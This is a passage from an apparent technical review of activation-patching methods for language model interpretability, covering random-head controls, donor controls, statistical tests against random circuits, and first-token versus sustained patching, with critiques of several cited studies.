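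The researchers first copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one story into another, just before the attention layer where the model turns the intermediate result into an answer. If the donor story's question led to Alice, the target model tended to give Alice's location in its own story, even though its question was about something else. They recorded how this transplant changed the output of each of that layer's 32 heads. They then started again from the untouched target run and wrote in the changes for a chosen set of heads:

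new output of head h = target output + (output under the transplant − target output)

for heads in the set, with all other heads in the layer left alone. This tests whether the chosen heads are enough to reproduce the effect of the whole transplant.

They ranked the heads on one set of problems and fixed the top eight before testing them on 200 new problems. The score is the rise in the predicted answer's logit minus the average rise in the logits of two other answers in the target story. In each table cell, the first number comes from changing the target story's facts with the donor fixed, and the second comes from changing the donor with the target fixed.

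| What the patch changes | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 1.48 / 1.14 | 1.44 / 1.09 | 1.18 / 1.11 |
| All 32 heads | 1.48 / 1.20 | 1.42 / 1.15 | 1.01 / 0.93 |
| Top 8 heads | 1.46 / 1.18 | 1.00 / 0.81 | 1.14 / 1.04 |
| Other 24 heads | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 0.41 | −0.14 / −0.12 |
| Bottom 8 heads | −0.08 / −0.07 | −0.14 / −0.12 | −0.17 / −0.14 |
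| Whole stream, top 8 held at target values | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Random sets of 8 that the top 8 beat | all | 255 of 255 | 63 of 63 |

The top eight heads reproduce 98% to 104% of the whole transplant's effect in Nemotron-H, 93% to 96% in Nano, and 69% to 75% in Granite-H. They beat every random set in all three models, with p-values of 1/256 in Granite-H and 1/64 in Nano. Granite-H has the smaller p-value, even though its top eight heads carry less of the effect, only because Kale and colleagues drew more random sets for it. When the top heads beat every random set, the p-value depends only on the number of sets drawn, so it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the heads account for.

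Patching all 24 heads outside the top eight reveals effects that patching only the bottom eight would miss. In Granite-H, these 24 heads together produce an effect of 0.52, about a third of the full effect. The bottom eight have a small negative effect on their own, so the contribution must come from the 16 heads in the middle of the ranking. In Nano, the other 24 heads work slightly against the answer, so patching the top eight alone has a larger effect than patching all 32.

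The answers changed less often than these shares suggest. Patching the top eight heads made the predicted answer the model's first choice among seven candidates in 40% of cases in Nemotron-H, 25% in Granite-H and 26% in Nano. The whole transplant did so in 42%, 38% and 28%, and the bottom eight in 3% to 4%. The top eight heads are therefore sufficient to reproduce most of the transplant's effect, but the transplant itself usually doesn't produce the predicted answer.

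Several recurrent layers carry the intermediate result to the attention layer. In another experiment in the paper, Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of three such layers in Nemotron-H, during a run that led to Alice, with outputs from a run that led to Bob. The altered run produced 31% of the effect on Bob's location that a full transplant from Bob's run would have, and kept 10% of the original effect on Alice's. As a control, they replaced the outputs of three nearby layers whose individual contributions were close to zero. This replacement produced 26% of Bob's effect but kept 72% of Alice's.

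Changing the control layers together evidently had an effect. The researchers saw a large difference between the important layers and the control only because they measured the loss of the old answer. The two differed little in how much they produced the new answer. In Granite-H, the control layers behaved as intended, producing 2% of Bob's effect and leaving 99% of Alice's.

### Formal tests against random circuits

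Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison with random sets into a suite of statistical tests. Their circuits consist of connections between heads and MLPs rather than heads alone. For each comparison, they built 100 random circuits. They built each one by adding the connections along random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit was large enough.

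Their sufficiency test is an isolation test that compares each circuit's outputs with the full model's. The proposed circuit wins a comparison if it matches the model more closely than a random circuit does, and the null hypothesis is that it wins less than 90% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the number of wins in 100 comparisons would follow a binomial distribution, with 96 or more wins about 2% of the time and 95 or more about 6% of the time. A circuit therefore has to win at least 96 to pass at the 5% level.

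The binomial test supports a stronger claim than the permutation test, because it estimates the share of random sets that the chosen set beats. A permutation p-value gives only the chance that an ordinary set would rank so highly. If a head set beats all B random sets drawn from a pool, we can say with 95% confidence that it beats at least a fraction 0.05^(1/B) of the whole pool. This fraction is about 99% for the 255 draws in Granite-H and 95% for the 63 draws in Nano.

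Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the random circuits. Outperforming random circuits of equal size is a weak test. Larger ones are harder to outperform because they keep more of the model and may contain the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit is solely responsible for the behavior, a random circuit should match its performance only when it contains that circuit, so the probability of matching it should be about equal to the probability of containing it. The indirect-object circuit and one for choosing a later year ("greater-than") still outperformed random circuits that kept 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from much smaller models, for repeating a sequence and for completing Python documentation, still outperformed random circuits that kept 30%.

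The result of the necessity test can depend on which connections the random circuits are drawn from. Shi and colleagues compared removing each of these four circuits with removing random circuits of the same size. In the easier comparison, they drew the random circuits only from connections outside the proposed circuit, and all four proposed circuits did significantly more damage. When they drew from the whole model, the Python circuit no longer did.

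When Shi and colleagues enlarged the random circuits, they found that replacing every connection in the model did less damage on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks than replacing only the proposed circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a similar prompt with key words changed, but not when they were zeros. Replacing everything reproduces the model's normal run on the changed prompt, while replacing one part mixes values from two runs. Damage under this kind of ablation therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of connections replaced, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

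Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal one rather than with random circuits. An ideal circuit should outperform the full model as often as the model outperforms it. When the circuit is removed, the model's remaining performance should be statistically unrelated to its original performance. Each connection in the circuit should also matter more than an irrelevant one. For this last test, the researchers added random paths to the circuit as a source of irrelevant connections and measured the effect of removing one of those connections.

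Two artificial circuits, compiled into transformers from known programs, passed all three tests. The sequence-repeating circuit passed the second and third, and the Python circuit passed only the third. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none, and the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the first and about 50% in the second without making either less faithful. So a circuit can be far better than random and still be incomplete or include many unnecessary connections.

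Later work has looked for stricter controls. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), random circuits of equal size scored at most 0.004 in five models, so almost any working circuit would score higher. The paper also tests a subject–verb agreement circuit on a different task. That circuit scored 0.0, while the task's own circuit scored between 0.911 and 0.964 in four models and 0.511 in the smallest. This rules out the possibility that any well-connected, functional circuit would score well.

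The equivalent control for heads is to patch the top set for another behaviour, though the result would be harder to interpret when the two behaviours share heads. In Saha Roy's study, the top 40 heads for a code's first letter and the top 40 for its later characters share 25 heads. If patching the second set also restored the first letter, this would show that the heads in the first set aren't specific to that letter, but they could still be necessary and sufficient for it.

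*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends varying the model as well as the set of heads, by running the complete analysis on randomized or partially trained versions of the model and comparing the results. It describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing example of this practice. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, where some activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict their sentiment from those activations.

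Repeating random-set tests of heads on an untrained network would be a useful addition. Even there, some heads will move the output more than others, so a top-ranked set could have a larger effect than random sets. Comparing effect sizes in the trained and untrained models would help separate what the model has learned from what the ranking procedure would produce anyway.

The paper considers beating random sets a weak test, because a trained network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and random draws are unlikely to find them. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose eight heads from 1,600, so beating 255 random sets shows that equally good sets are uncommon, but billions could still exist.

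## Checking that the donor's content causes the change

If patching the chosen heads has a larger effect than patching random heads, the choice of heads matters, but this doesn't show that the copied values do. Suppose that patching eight chosen heads changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", while patching eight random heads changes nothing. The chosen heads may have carried information about "Paris" from the donor run. Or they may normally make the model favor "Rome", so that replacing their values with almost any others would make it give its next most likely answer, "Paris". The second explanation is most plausible when the model has only two likely answers, as with a true-or-false question.

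Patching random heads can't show whether the donor's content or the disturbance itself causes the change, because disturbing unimportant heads has little effect in either case. To tell them apart, the control should keep the same heads, positions and target prompts, and change only the activations patched in.

### What each donor rules out

In the running example, writing values from the Eiffel Tower run into eight heads makes the model answer "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt. A researcher could write other values into the same heads.

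| Donor | Example | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own values | The Colosseum run | Any change in the output points to a fault in the patching |
| Unrelated prompt | "My favourite colour is" | If "Paris" still wins, any real activations would do |
| Same kind of prompt, different details | "Big Ben is in" | "London" should rise; if "Paris" wins, the copied city isn't the cause |
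| Same answer, different prompt | "The Louvre is in" | If this works equally well, the heads carry the city rather than the landmark |
| Random activations | Random numbers in place of each head's output | If "Paris" still wins, overwriting the heads is enough |
| Random direction of equal size | A random push added to each head's output | If "Paris" still wins, a push of that size is enough |

For the last control, let d = r_donor − r_target be the change that the real patch makes to a head's output. The researcher draws a random vector u of length 1 and writes

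r_control = r_target + |d| u

A random push is an easy control to beat. It leaves r_target in place, so it can't test whether erasing the head's own output caused the change. Mean-ablating the same heads tests that directly. A random push also has little effect along any particular direction that later layers use. In a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, the size in Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with any given direction.

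The Big Ben donor is a much stricter test because, if the donor's content causes the change, the model should give a specific new answer. A disturbance might produce "Paris" by chance, but it is unlikely to produce "Paris" with one donor and "London" with another.

Writing the target's own values back into the heads is mainly useful when the real donor has no effect. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) uses this control to check that unstable patching doesn't explain the lack of effect. Its real donors share the target's template, items and answer format but require a different computation. According to the paper, a small shift in the answers' log-probabilities that leaves their order unchanged shows that the patch affected the model, but not that the heads transfer a computation.

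### The same rule with different tokens

Wessel studied three-token patterns in which the third token repeats either the first or the second. In the proposed circuit, abstraction heads convert the tokens in the examples into roles, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the token with that role. In the standard test, the donor and target prompts end with the same two tokens, so a successful patch might have copied the answer token rather than the rule. Wessel therefore used a donor with different details.

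Wessel therefore added shuffled donors, which follow the same rule as the target but share no tokens with it. A shuffled donor's own answer doesn't appear in the target prompt, so copying it wouldn't help the model complete the target correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct completions over 200 prompts. The two donor columns show results from patching only the induction heads, and the last column shows results from patching random heads outside the circuit.

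| Model | Examples in target | Token repeated | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 0 | First | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0 | First | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0 | Second | 2.5 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1 | First | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | First | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
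| Qwen 3-4B | 1 | First | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, shuffled donors work as well as matched ones, so its induction heads seem to carry the rule independently of the tokens. In Gemma, shuffled donors produce about 70% of the matched donors' improvement, and in Qwen they produce about half. Wessel suggests that the heads in these two models also carry some information about the particular tokens. With 200 prompts, Gemma's gap between 31% and 23% could be noise, but the gap between 70.5% and 54% is too large for that.

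The shuffled test covers only the induction heads. Retrieval heads in a matched donor run may already contain the correct token, and patching them alone raised accuracy with no examples to 48% in Llama (first token repeated) and 60% in Qwen (second token repeated). Wessel argues that the circuit doesn't simply inject the answer, partly because patching the retrieval heads alone reached only 18% in Gemma, but this argument is weaker for Llama and Qwen. Patching all the stages from a shuffled donor would show how much of the full circuit's effect depends on a copied answer.

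Switching the donor's rule switched the completion, which a general disturbance could not easily do. This is still the best evidence that the donor's content matters. But those patches included the retrieval heads, so the result doesn't show whether the donor supplied the rule or the answer. The shuffled donors help distinguish between the two.

Wessel also ran a random-direction control. For each rule, Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads into one vector. Adding this vector to Gemma's residual stream at 25 times its original size raised accuracy from 1% to 86% when the model had to repeat the first token. With a random vector of equal length, accuracy was 0%. When the model had to repeat the second token, the random vector lowered accuracy from 11% to 0.5%, so it evidently damaged the model. The control shows that not every large vector raises accuracy, but a vector that damages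 the model is a weak comparison.

### Reasoning borrowed from another question

Using a donor from another question can also separate a general signal from the details of one problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied 32 arithmetic word problems in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) in the donor run and answered directly in the target run.

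The researchers copied head outputs from individual words of the reasoning into the target run, at the position just after "The answer is". No single head had a meaningful effect, so they took the three strongest heads for each part of speech, such as nouns or numbers, and patched them all at once.

The first measure of the result, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the patched run's next-token probabilities with those of the run that included reasoning. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. The second measure is how much of the margin between the correct answer and its strongest competitor patching recovers.

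| Values written into the heads | Average divergence | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0 |
| Reasoning on the same question | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Reasoning on another question | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Random activations | 0.402 | −0.003 |

Patching in random activations left the output slightly further from the reference than not patching. A donor with reasoning on another question gave 88% of the matched donor's reduction in divergence, but only 54% of its recovery. So most of the movement towards the reference didn't depend on the question, but about half of the shift towards the correct answer did.

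Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry a partly reusable signal that supports reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that any of these donors makes the model more confident that a number comes next. A donor from another question's direct-answer run would help test this, because it has the answer format without the reasoning. The effect on the answer is also modest, since a recovery of 0.178 would not change "Rome" to "Paris" in the running example, where the threshold is 0.31.

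A more serious problem with the comparison is that the researchers chose new heads for every donor. For each question, they searched for the heads that worked best with that donor, then tested those heads on the same question. This gives reasoning from another question a good chance of helping by luck. In one addition problem, the model's own reasoning lowered the answer's probability from 28% to 22%, while reasoning from a subtraction problem raised it to 55%.

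The search could try only one random vector for each head, but with real reasoning it could try a value for every part of speech. The published algorithm also has no step that scales the random vectors to the size of real activations. Keeping the matched donor's heads and changing only the values would fix the first problem and make the second easy to check.

Comparing the selected heads with random heads isn't enough to show that the donor's content causes the change. With reasoning, the model normally solved 21 of the 32 problems. It solved none when Dura and colleagues zeroed the heads they had selected by divergence using matched donors, 4 when they zeroed the heads selected using random activations, and 12 when they zeroed random heads. They suggest that searching with random activations favours heads that are sensitive to any perturbation. Zeroing such heads can do much more damage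 than zeroing random ones, even if the selected heads carry nothing from the donor.

### Easy and hard controls for one effect

The choice of control can change an effect from three times as large as the one it is compared with to ninety times as large. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems containing a detail that can't affect the answer. In one problem, the model has to find the torque on a machine, which is 6.928 N·m, and the text also mentions the torque of a separate machine nearby. Changing the second machine's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 10 nats.

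Their main intervention removes four heads in layer 16 instead of patching them from a donor. The score is the share of the drop in log-probability that disappears when the heads are removed. A score of 1 means the drop is gone, and a score above 1 means it has reversed. The averages below cover 20 problems in which the irrelevant detail had a large effect.

| Intervention | Share of the drop removed | Main effect divided by this |
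|---|---|---|
| Remove four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 | – |
| Random perturbation of equal size | 0.021 | 89 |
| Same removal in layer 10 | 0.374 | 5.0 |
| Donor problem with the same answer | 0.405 | 4.6 |
| Donor problem with an irrelevant detail that barely affects confidence | 0.590 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated donor problem | −0.037 | – |

A paper that reported only the random perturbation could describe the main effect as about ninety times larger than its control. Against the harder controls, the effect is three to five times larger. All these ratios are correct, but the largest mainly reflects how little a random perturbation does. Halving the control's effect from 0.021 to 0.0105 would double the ratio to 178 without changing anything about the heads. Differences are less misleading here. The main effect is 1.85 above that of the random perturbation and 1.28 above that of the hardest donor.

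Even the ratio of three may be too high, because part of the main effect is overshoot. Capping each problem's score at 1 lowers the main average to 0.969, which could be as little as 1.6 times the hardest donor's score. Mishra and colleagues attribute 68% of the effect of head 11, the strongest head, specifically to the model's sensitivity to irrelevant details. They get this figure by subtracting the hardest donor's 0.590 from the head's score of 1.848, which assumes that the two effects add. They had also planned a control with renamed variables, but an error in choosing the donors left no usable results.

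The unrelated donor's result is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues treat its near-zero score as expected, which it would be if the experiment tested whether a donor can transfer an answer. But this is a removal experiment, so if the heads carry the irrelevant detail's influence, overwriting them with unrelated values should also erase that influence, and the drop should have disappeared. Perhaps the donor patches didn't cover the same heads and positions, or removing the heads has a separate effect, like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

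The paper's conclusion recommends comparing a monitor that reads a model's activations with the simplest baseline that could explain the monitor's accuracy. It warns that a random-direction baseline makes the monitor look better than it is. Similarly, when testing a set of heads, the most informative comparison donor shares as much as possible with the real donor except the content that the heads supposedly carry.

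### Combining the two kinds of control

Pairing the right or wrong heads with the right or wrong donor gives four experiments. In the hypothetical results below, the right donor is the Eiffel Tower prompt and the wrong donor is the Big Ben prompt. The wrong heads are a random set of equal size from the same layers. Each number is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes to "Paris".

| Right heads, right donor | Right heads, wrong donor | Wrong heads, right donor | Wrong heads, wrong donor | Conclusion |
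|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | The chosen heads carry content that produces "Paris" |
| 80 | 75 | 2 | 2 | Disturbing the chosen heads is enough, whatever the donor |
| 80 | 2 | 75 | 2 | The donor's content matters, but many sets of heads can supply it |
| 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 | Almost any patch produces "Paris" |

Comparing only the first and last experiments can't distinguish the top three patterns, because the rate falls from 80% to 2% in all of them. Dura and colleagues' comparison of matched donors with random activations has this weakness, because the heads and values changed together. Wessel varied the donor and the heads separately, and the results fit the top row much better.

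## Patching the first token or the whole answer

Many of the tests described so far score only the first token the model generates after the patch. Most answers are longer, so a researcher also has to decide how long to keep patching. In first-token patching, the researcher replaces the heads' values with the donor's only in the forward pass that produces the first new token, and the model generates the rest without further patching. In sustained patching, the researcher repeats the patch at every generation step or over a window of several steps. The same heads can change the answer under one schedule but not the other.

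### What survives a first-token patch

During generation, a model usually stores the keys and values that each layer has computed, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Only the newest token passes through the network, and the heads at its position read the stored keys and values of earlier tokens.

Suppose a researcher patches eight heads at the last token of the prompt, in the first pass only. The patch can affect later steps through the token the model wrote, which is now part of the text, and through the stored keys and values at the patched position. Layers above the patched heads computed these keys and values from a residual stream that included the donor's head outputs, so later tokens can still read some of that information. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, and the eight heads run unpatched on the target's text at each new position.

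The earlier a patch is in the network, the more layers of stored keys and values it can change. In a 32-layer model, a patch in layer 5 can change them in the 27 layers that follow. A patch in the last layer changes none, so it affects later tokens only through the token the model writes. If the software recomputes the whole text at every step with the patch switched off, it restores the original keys and values. Two researchers using different software could therefore patch the same heads at the first token and get different long answers.

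To compare the schedules, suppose the Eiffel Tower prompt produces "Paris, in northern France" and the Colosseum prompt produces "Rome, in central Italy". Each answer has five tokens, counting the comma. The Colosseum run is the target.

| Step | Newest token | First-token patching | Sustained patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "in" (end of prompt) | Heads hold donor values; the model writes "Paris" | The same |
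| 2 | "Paris" | Heads compute their own values; the model writes a comma | Heads hold the donor's values from "Paris"; the model writes a comma |
| 3 | comma | Own values; the model writes "in" | Donor's values from the comma; the model writes "in" |
| 4 | "in" | Own values; "Paris" points to "northern", "Colosseum" to "central" | Donor's values from the second "in" add support for "northern" |
| 5 | "northern" or "central" | Own values; "France" or "Italy" | Donor's values from "northern" add support for "France" |

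The schedules first differ at step 4. After a first-token patch, the model's input is "The Colosseum is in Paris, in", and it has to continue a text that contradicts what it learned in training. The full answer might be "Paris, in central Italy", which a researcher would count as a flip when scoring the first token but as a failure when scoring the whole answer.

### The right first token is often not enough

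Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how often this happens with factual questions. They gave eight models 500 questions each and took the cases in which a model did not rank the correct first token above all other words. They then edited the final state, the vector from which the model computes its logits. If h is that vector, u is the unit vector for the correct token in the output matrix, π is the current projection of h on u, and T is the median projection in the model's own successful answers, the edited state is

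h′ = h + (T − π)u

They made this edit at the first step only and let the model write the rest. The correct first token appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures, depending on the model, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Pushing the state equally far in a random direction almost never produced the right first token. The researchers also blocked tokens without letters or digits at the first step, but the blocking explains little of the effect. In five further models, blocking alone gave 1.5% to 5.0% correct answers, and adding the edit raised this to 20.7% to 37.1%.

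This experiment edits the final state rather than patching attention heads. Because the edit comes after the last layer, it doesn't change the stored keys and values, and it does little more than choose the first token. The experiment therefore measures how often the model completes the answer correctly once it has the right first token, which happened in roughly 35% to 45% of the recovered cases. The share is low partly because different names can begin with the same token. For example, "New" is a correct start for "New Orleans", but the model may continue with "York".

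When Ruscio and Thompson also adjusted the support for the competing token, first-token recovery rose to between 85.3% and 97.0%, but the share of correct full answers barely improved, staying between 30.5% and 36.9%.

Patching heads could do better than the final-state edit because it can also change the stored keys and values. In other experiments that come closer to head patching, Ruscio and Thompson found pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, only one of which succeeded, and copied activations from the successful prompt into the other. Copying the residual stream at the start of the last quarter of the layers recovered the first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the donor prompt asked a different question. Copying only the attention outputs in those late layers recovered it in 24.4% to 64.0% of cases, compared with up to 35.5%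 with a different-question donor. They scored only the first token, so the results don't show whether such patches produce more complete answers than the final-state edit.

A single token can still affect text that comes much later. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write out their reasoning. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be much longer than reasoning that begins with "To" or "First". They took existing reasoning, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. In the smallest model, replacing a first token associated with long reasoning with "To" cut the average remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit had not simply broken the model.

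Liu and colleagues traced much of the first token's influence to a small share of later positions, where it strongly affects what comes next. Blocking attention to the first token at those positions closed 51% to 96% of the gap in length between answers starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay". A first-token patch could therefore change the length and style of a whole answer even if the patched heads only selected its first word.

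A control can separate the two routes by running the target without a patch but forcing it to begin with the donor's first token. If forcing "Paris" produces the same full answers as patching the eight heads, the token the heads selected explains their lasting effect. If patching produces "northern France" much more often than forcing does, the altered keys and values probably also carry information about the donor.

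Both schedules also assume that the answer begins at the first token. If a model starts with "The answer is", a patch at the first step tests its choice of "The". Ruscio and Thompson dealt with this by adding three worked examples to each prompt. They also required that more than 70% of each model's fully correct answers begin with a token from an accepted answer, and at least 94.7% did.

### How much the model may write after a patch

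Whether a first-token patch appears to work can depend on the answer's length limit. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched the residual stream rather than heads. In the donor run, the model solved a school mathematics problem step by step, and in the target run it was instructed to give only the answer. They copied the state of one reasoning token, at one layer, into the last position of the target's prompt, then let the model write freely. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned.

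The best patches came from the first quarter of the reasoning, but only when the model could write enough tokens. Under the two longer length limits, the best single combination of token position and layer in that quarter solved 71% and 80% of the problems, while no combination from the other three quarters solved more than 24%. With fewer than 25 tokens available, the last quarter did best, but only after the researchers had searched at least 50 combinations.

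The text that followed the patches suggests why. Llama's answer was correct 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when the patch led to a bare answer. A state from early in the reasoning seems to start the model reasoning, and the model then works out the answer in the text it writes. The state itself probably doesn't contain the answer.

If these runs stopped after 20 tokens, early states would appear to carry almost nothing useful. At 400 tokens the effect is large, but part of it comes from the model's ordinary ability to solve the problem once it starts writing. Controls therefore need the same length limit as the main patch. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of equal size, 20.7% of those patches still led to the correct answer, so a disturbance alone is sometimes enough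 to start the model reasoning.

### Finding a donor for every step

Sustained patching needs donor values for each step. The obvious choice is a step-aligned donor, which supplies the values from its own matching step. This works in the five-token example because both answers have the same structure. But suppose the target continues with "Paris. It" where the donor had "Paris, in". At step 4, the heads in the donor run were processing "in" and helping to produce "northern", so the patch pushes the target towards "northern" right after "It". The result may be nonsense, or the text may shift back towards the donor's wording.

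Even a perfect result with a step-aligned donor is ambiguous. The heads may carry the fact that the landmark is in Paris, or they may carry the next word of the donor's answer at each step, in which case the patch supplies the donor's text one word at a time.

A mean donor avoids the alignment problem by using the average of each head's output over many donor runs or positions. The researcher can patch in the same values at every step, whatever the target has written so far. But an average over many landmarks loses information about the particular city, as in mean-ablation, and an average over positions loses information about how far the sentence has progressed. Mean donors work much better for behaviours that persist through an answer, such as lying or writing in verse, than for individual facts.

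Teacher forcing keeps the texts identical by making the model read an answer that the researcher supplies, instead of its own output. The researcher can run both prompts with the same answer, patch at every position, and measure how likely the patched model is to produce that answer. The values line up well between the two runs, but the test doesn't show what the model would write on its own.

The researcher can also teacher-force the donor while the target generates freely, by appending each new target token to the donor's prompt and running the donor again. If the target has generated "Paris. It", the donor's input becomes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It", and its heads' activations can be patched in at the next step. This doubles the number of forward passes. The target's text may also contradict the donor's prompt, giving an input such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and then the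 donor's activations no longer represent a normal run about the Eiffel Tower.

Liu and colleagues applied this kind of alignment to next-token probabilities instead of activations. At the positions most sensitive to the opening word, they sampled from the probabilities the model would have given if only the opening word had been swapped and every later token had stayed the same. This changed the length of the reasoning in both directions, even though the original opening word remained in the text.

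| Donor | What it supplies at step t | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Step-aligned | The donor run's own values from step t | Stops matching once the texts diverge |
| Mean | The same average at every step | Loses the details of the individual prompt |
| Teacher-forced, fixed answer | Values from the same position in a fixed text | Scores a given text instead of free generation |
| Teacher-forced, running | Values from the donor prompt followed by the target's text so far | Costs a second run, and the donor may read text that contradicts its prompt |

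### Patching only the prompt

Patching only the prompt also avoids the donor problem. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) did this with Qwen3 models, using instructions such as "no commas" that a model obeyed in only one of its two modes, with or without written reasoning. Each patch replaced the entire attention or MLP output of one layer at every prompt position that the two modes shared. The model then wrote up to 4,096 tokens freely.

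The code applies the patch only during the pass that reads the prompt. According to Senthil Kumar, the patch would otherwise write the stored prompt activations over every generated token and contaminate the rest of the text. Any patching hook carries this risk, because the software calls the hook again at each generation step. A researcher who forgets to switch the hook off will be running sustained patching with values from the wrong positions.

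The restriction is sound, but the study's results are hard to interpret. Depending on model size, patches restored instruction-following in an average of 32% to 58% of cases for instructions that require an exact form, and 14% to 40% for those that require counting or planning. Senthil Kumar concludes that the prompt's activations more often contain what the model needs to produce an exact form than what it needs to count or plan.

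However, the two prompts are identical until the no-reasoning version adds an empty reasoning block. In this kind of model, activations at a position depend only on that token and earlier ones. The donor's activations should therefore equal the target's at every shared position, apart from rounding, so the patch should have no effect.

The results look like those of a patch with no effect. In the 4-billion-parameter model, patching attention outputs, MLP outputs or whole layers restored the planning instructions at the same average rate, 40.0%. Layer depth also made little difference. Rounding errors can change a close choice between two tokens, and the texts can then diverge over thousands of tokens. Small differences between the original runs and the patching runs could have the same effect. Running the target again with its own values written back would show how many of these cases recover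 without a donor.

The paper also describes how one could patch single heads by slicing the attention output after the projection. Huang found this error in other code, so anyone adapting the method for heads would need to move the hook to before the projection.

### One patched step or four

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, compares patches of different lengths, though in the residual stream rather than in attention heads. Akarlar ran each prompt 20 times with random sampling on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to find prompts that produced both correct and false answers. For example, the model sometimes completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes wrongly with "Yangon".

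The patches copied one layer's state from a correct run into a false one, or the reverse. Both runs have the same prompt, so their states are identical until their generated tokens differ. Akarlar therefore patched from step 1, the paper's number for the pass that reads the first generated token. This is one step later than first-token patching as defined here.

Patching layer 20 for one step corrected 12.5% of false runs, and patching it for four steps corrected 33.3%. In the opposite direction, patching for a single step turned up to 87.5% of correct runs into false ones. Akarlar concludes that a one-step intervention is enough to cause an error, but correcting a false run takes sustained intervention.

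The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each figure comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, so the rise from 12.5% to 33.3% is from 3 successes to 8. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17. Even that is probably too low, because the test treats the three trials on each prompt as independent.

The paper also reports the same one-step patch in layer 20 several times, with very different results.

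| Experiment | False runs corrected | Correct runs made false |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of steps | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Varying the layer | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Varying the step | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Comparing donors | 33.3% | – |

The correction rate for patching one step ranged from 12.5% to 33.3%, and the rate for four steps was also 33.3%, so the apparent benefit of a longer patch could easily be noise. Patching more steps also raised the share of correct runs that became false, from 58.3% to 75.0%. The paper's data therefore don't show that only correction benefits from a longer patch.

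The high rate of corruption may also have a simpler explanation, because the model usually seems to answer these prompts falsely when it samples again, with or without a patch. The method section lists step 0 among the steps tested. The donor and target states are identical at step 0, so a patch there can't change anything, yet the paper reports that 58% to 67% of correct runs became false at every step. The unpatched model answered correctly in only 10.4% of new samples. The paper compares corruption with this rate of correct answers, but the relevant baseline is the rate of false ones.

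The donor controls for correction are better. Patching from a correct run on a different prompt corrected 12.5% of false runs, as did patching from another false run on the same prompt. Both rates are close to the 10.4% baseline and well below the 33.3% for a matched correct donor. The matched donor's rate differs from the baseline with p = 0.025 and from the rate for the different-prompt donor with p = 0.056. But these comparisons use the highest of the four one-step results. The 20.8% from the layer experiment is 5 successes in 24, which isn't significantly above the baseline.

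Akarlar ran these controls for one step only. An unrelated donor might also correct more answers when patched for four steps instead of one, so the 33.3% for the longer patch has no proper comparison. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and calls for at least 100 trials per condition.

### Choosing heads for long answers

The schedule also affects which heads a researcher should test. A ranking based on the first token favours heads that influence how an answer begins. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the log-probability of the donor's first token and nothing to the rest, while head B adds 0.2 to each of 20 tokens. Head A ranks first on the first token, but head B's effect on the whole answer is 4.0, twice that of head A.

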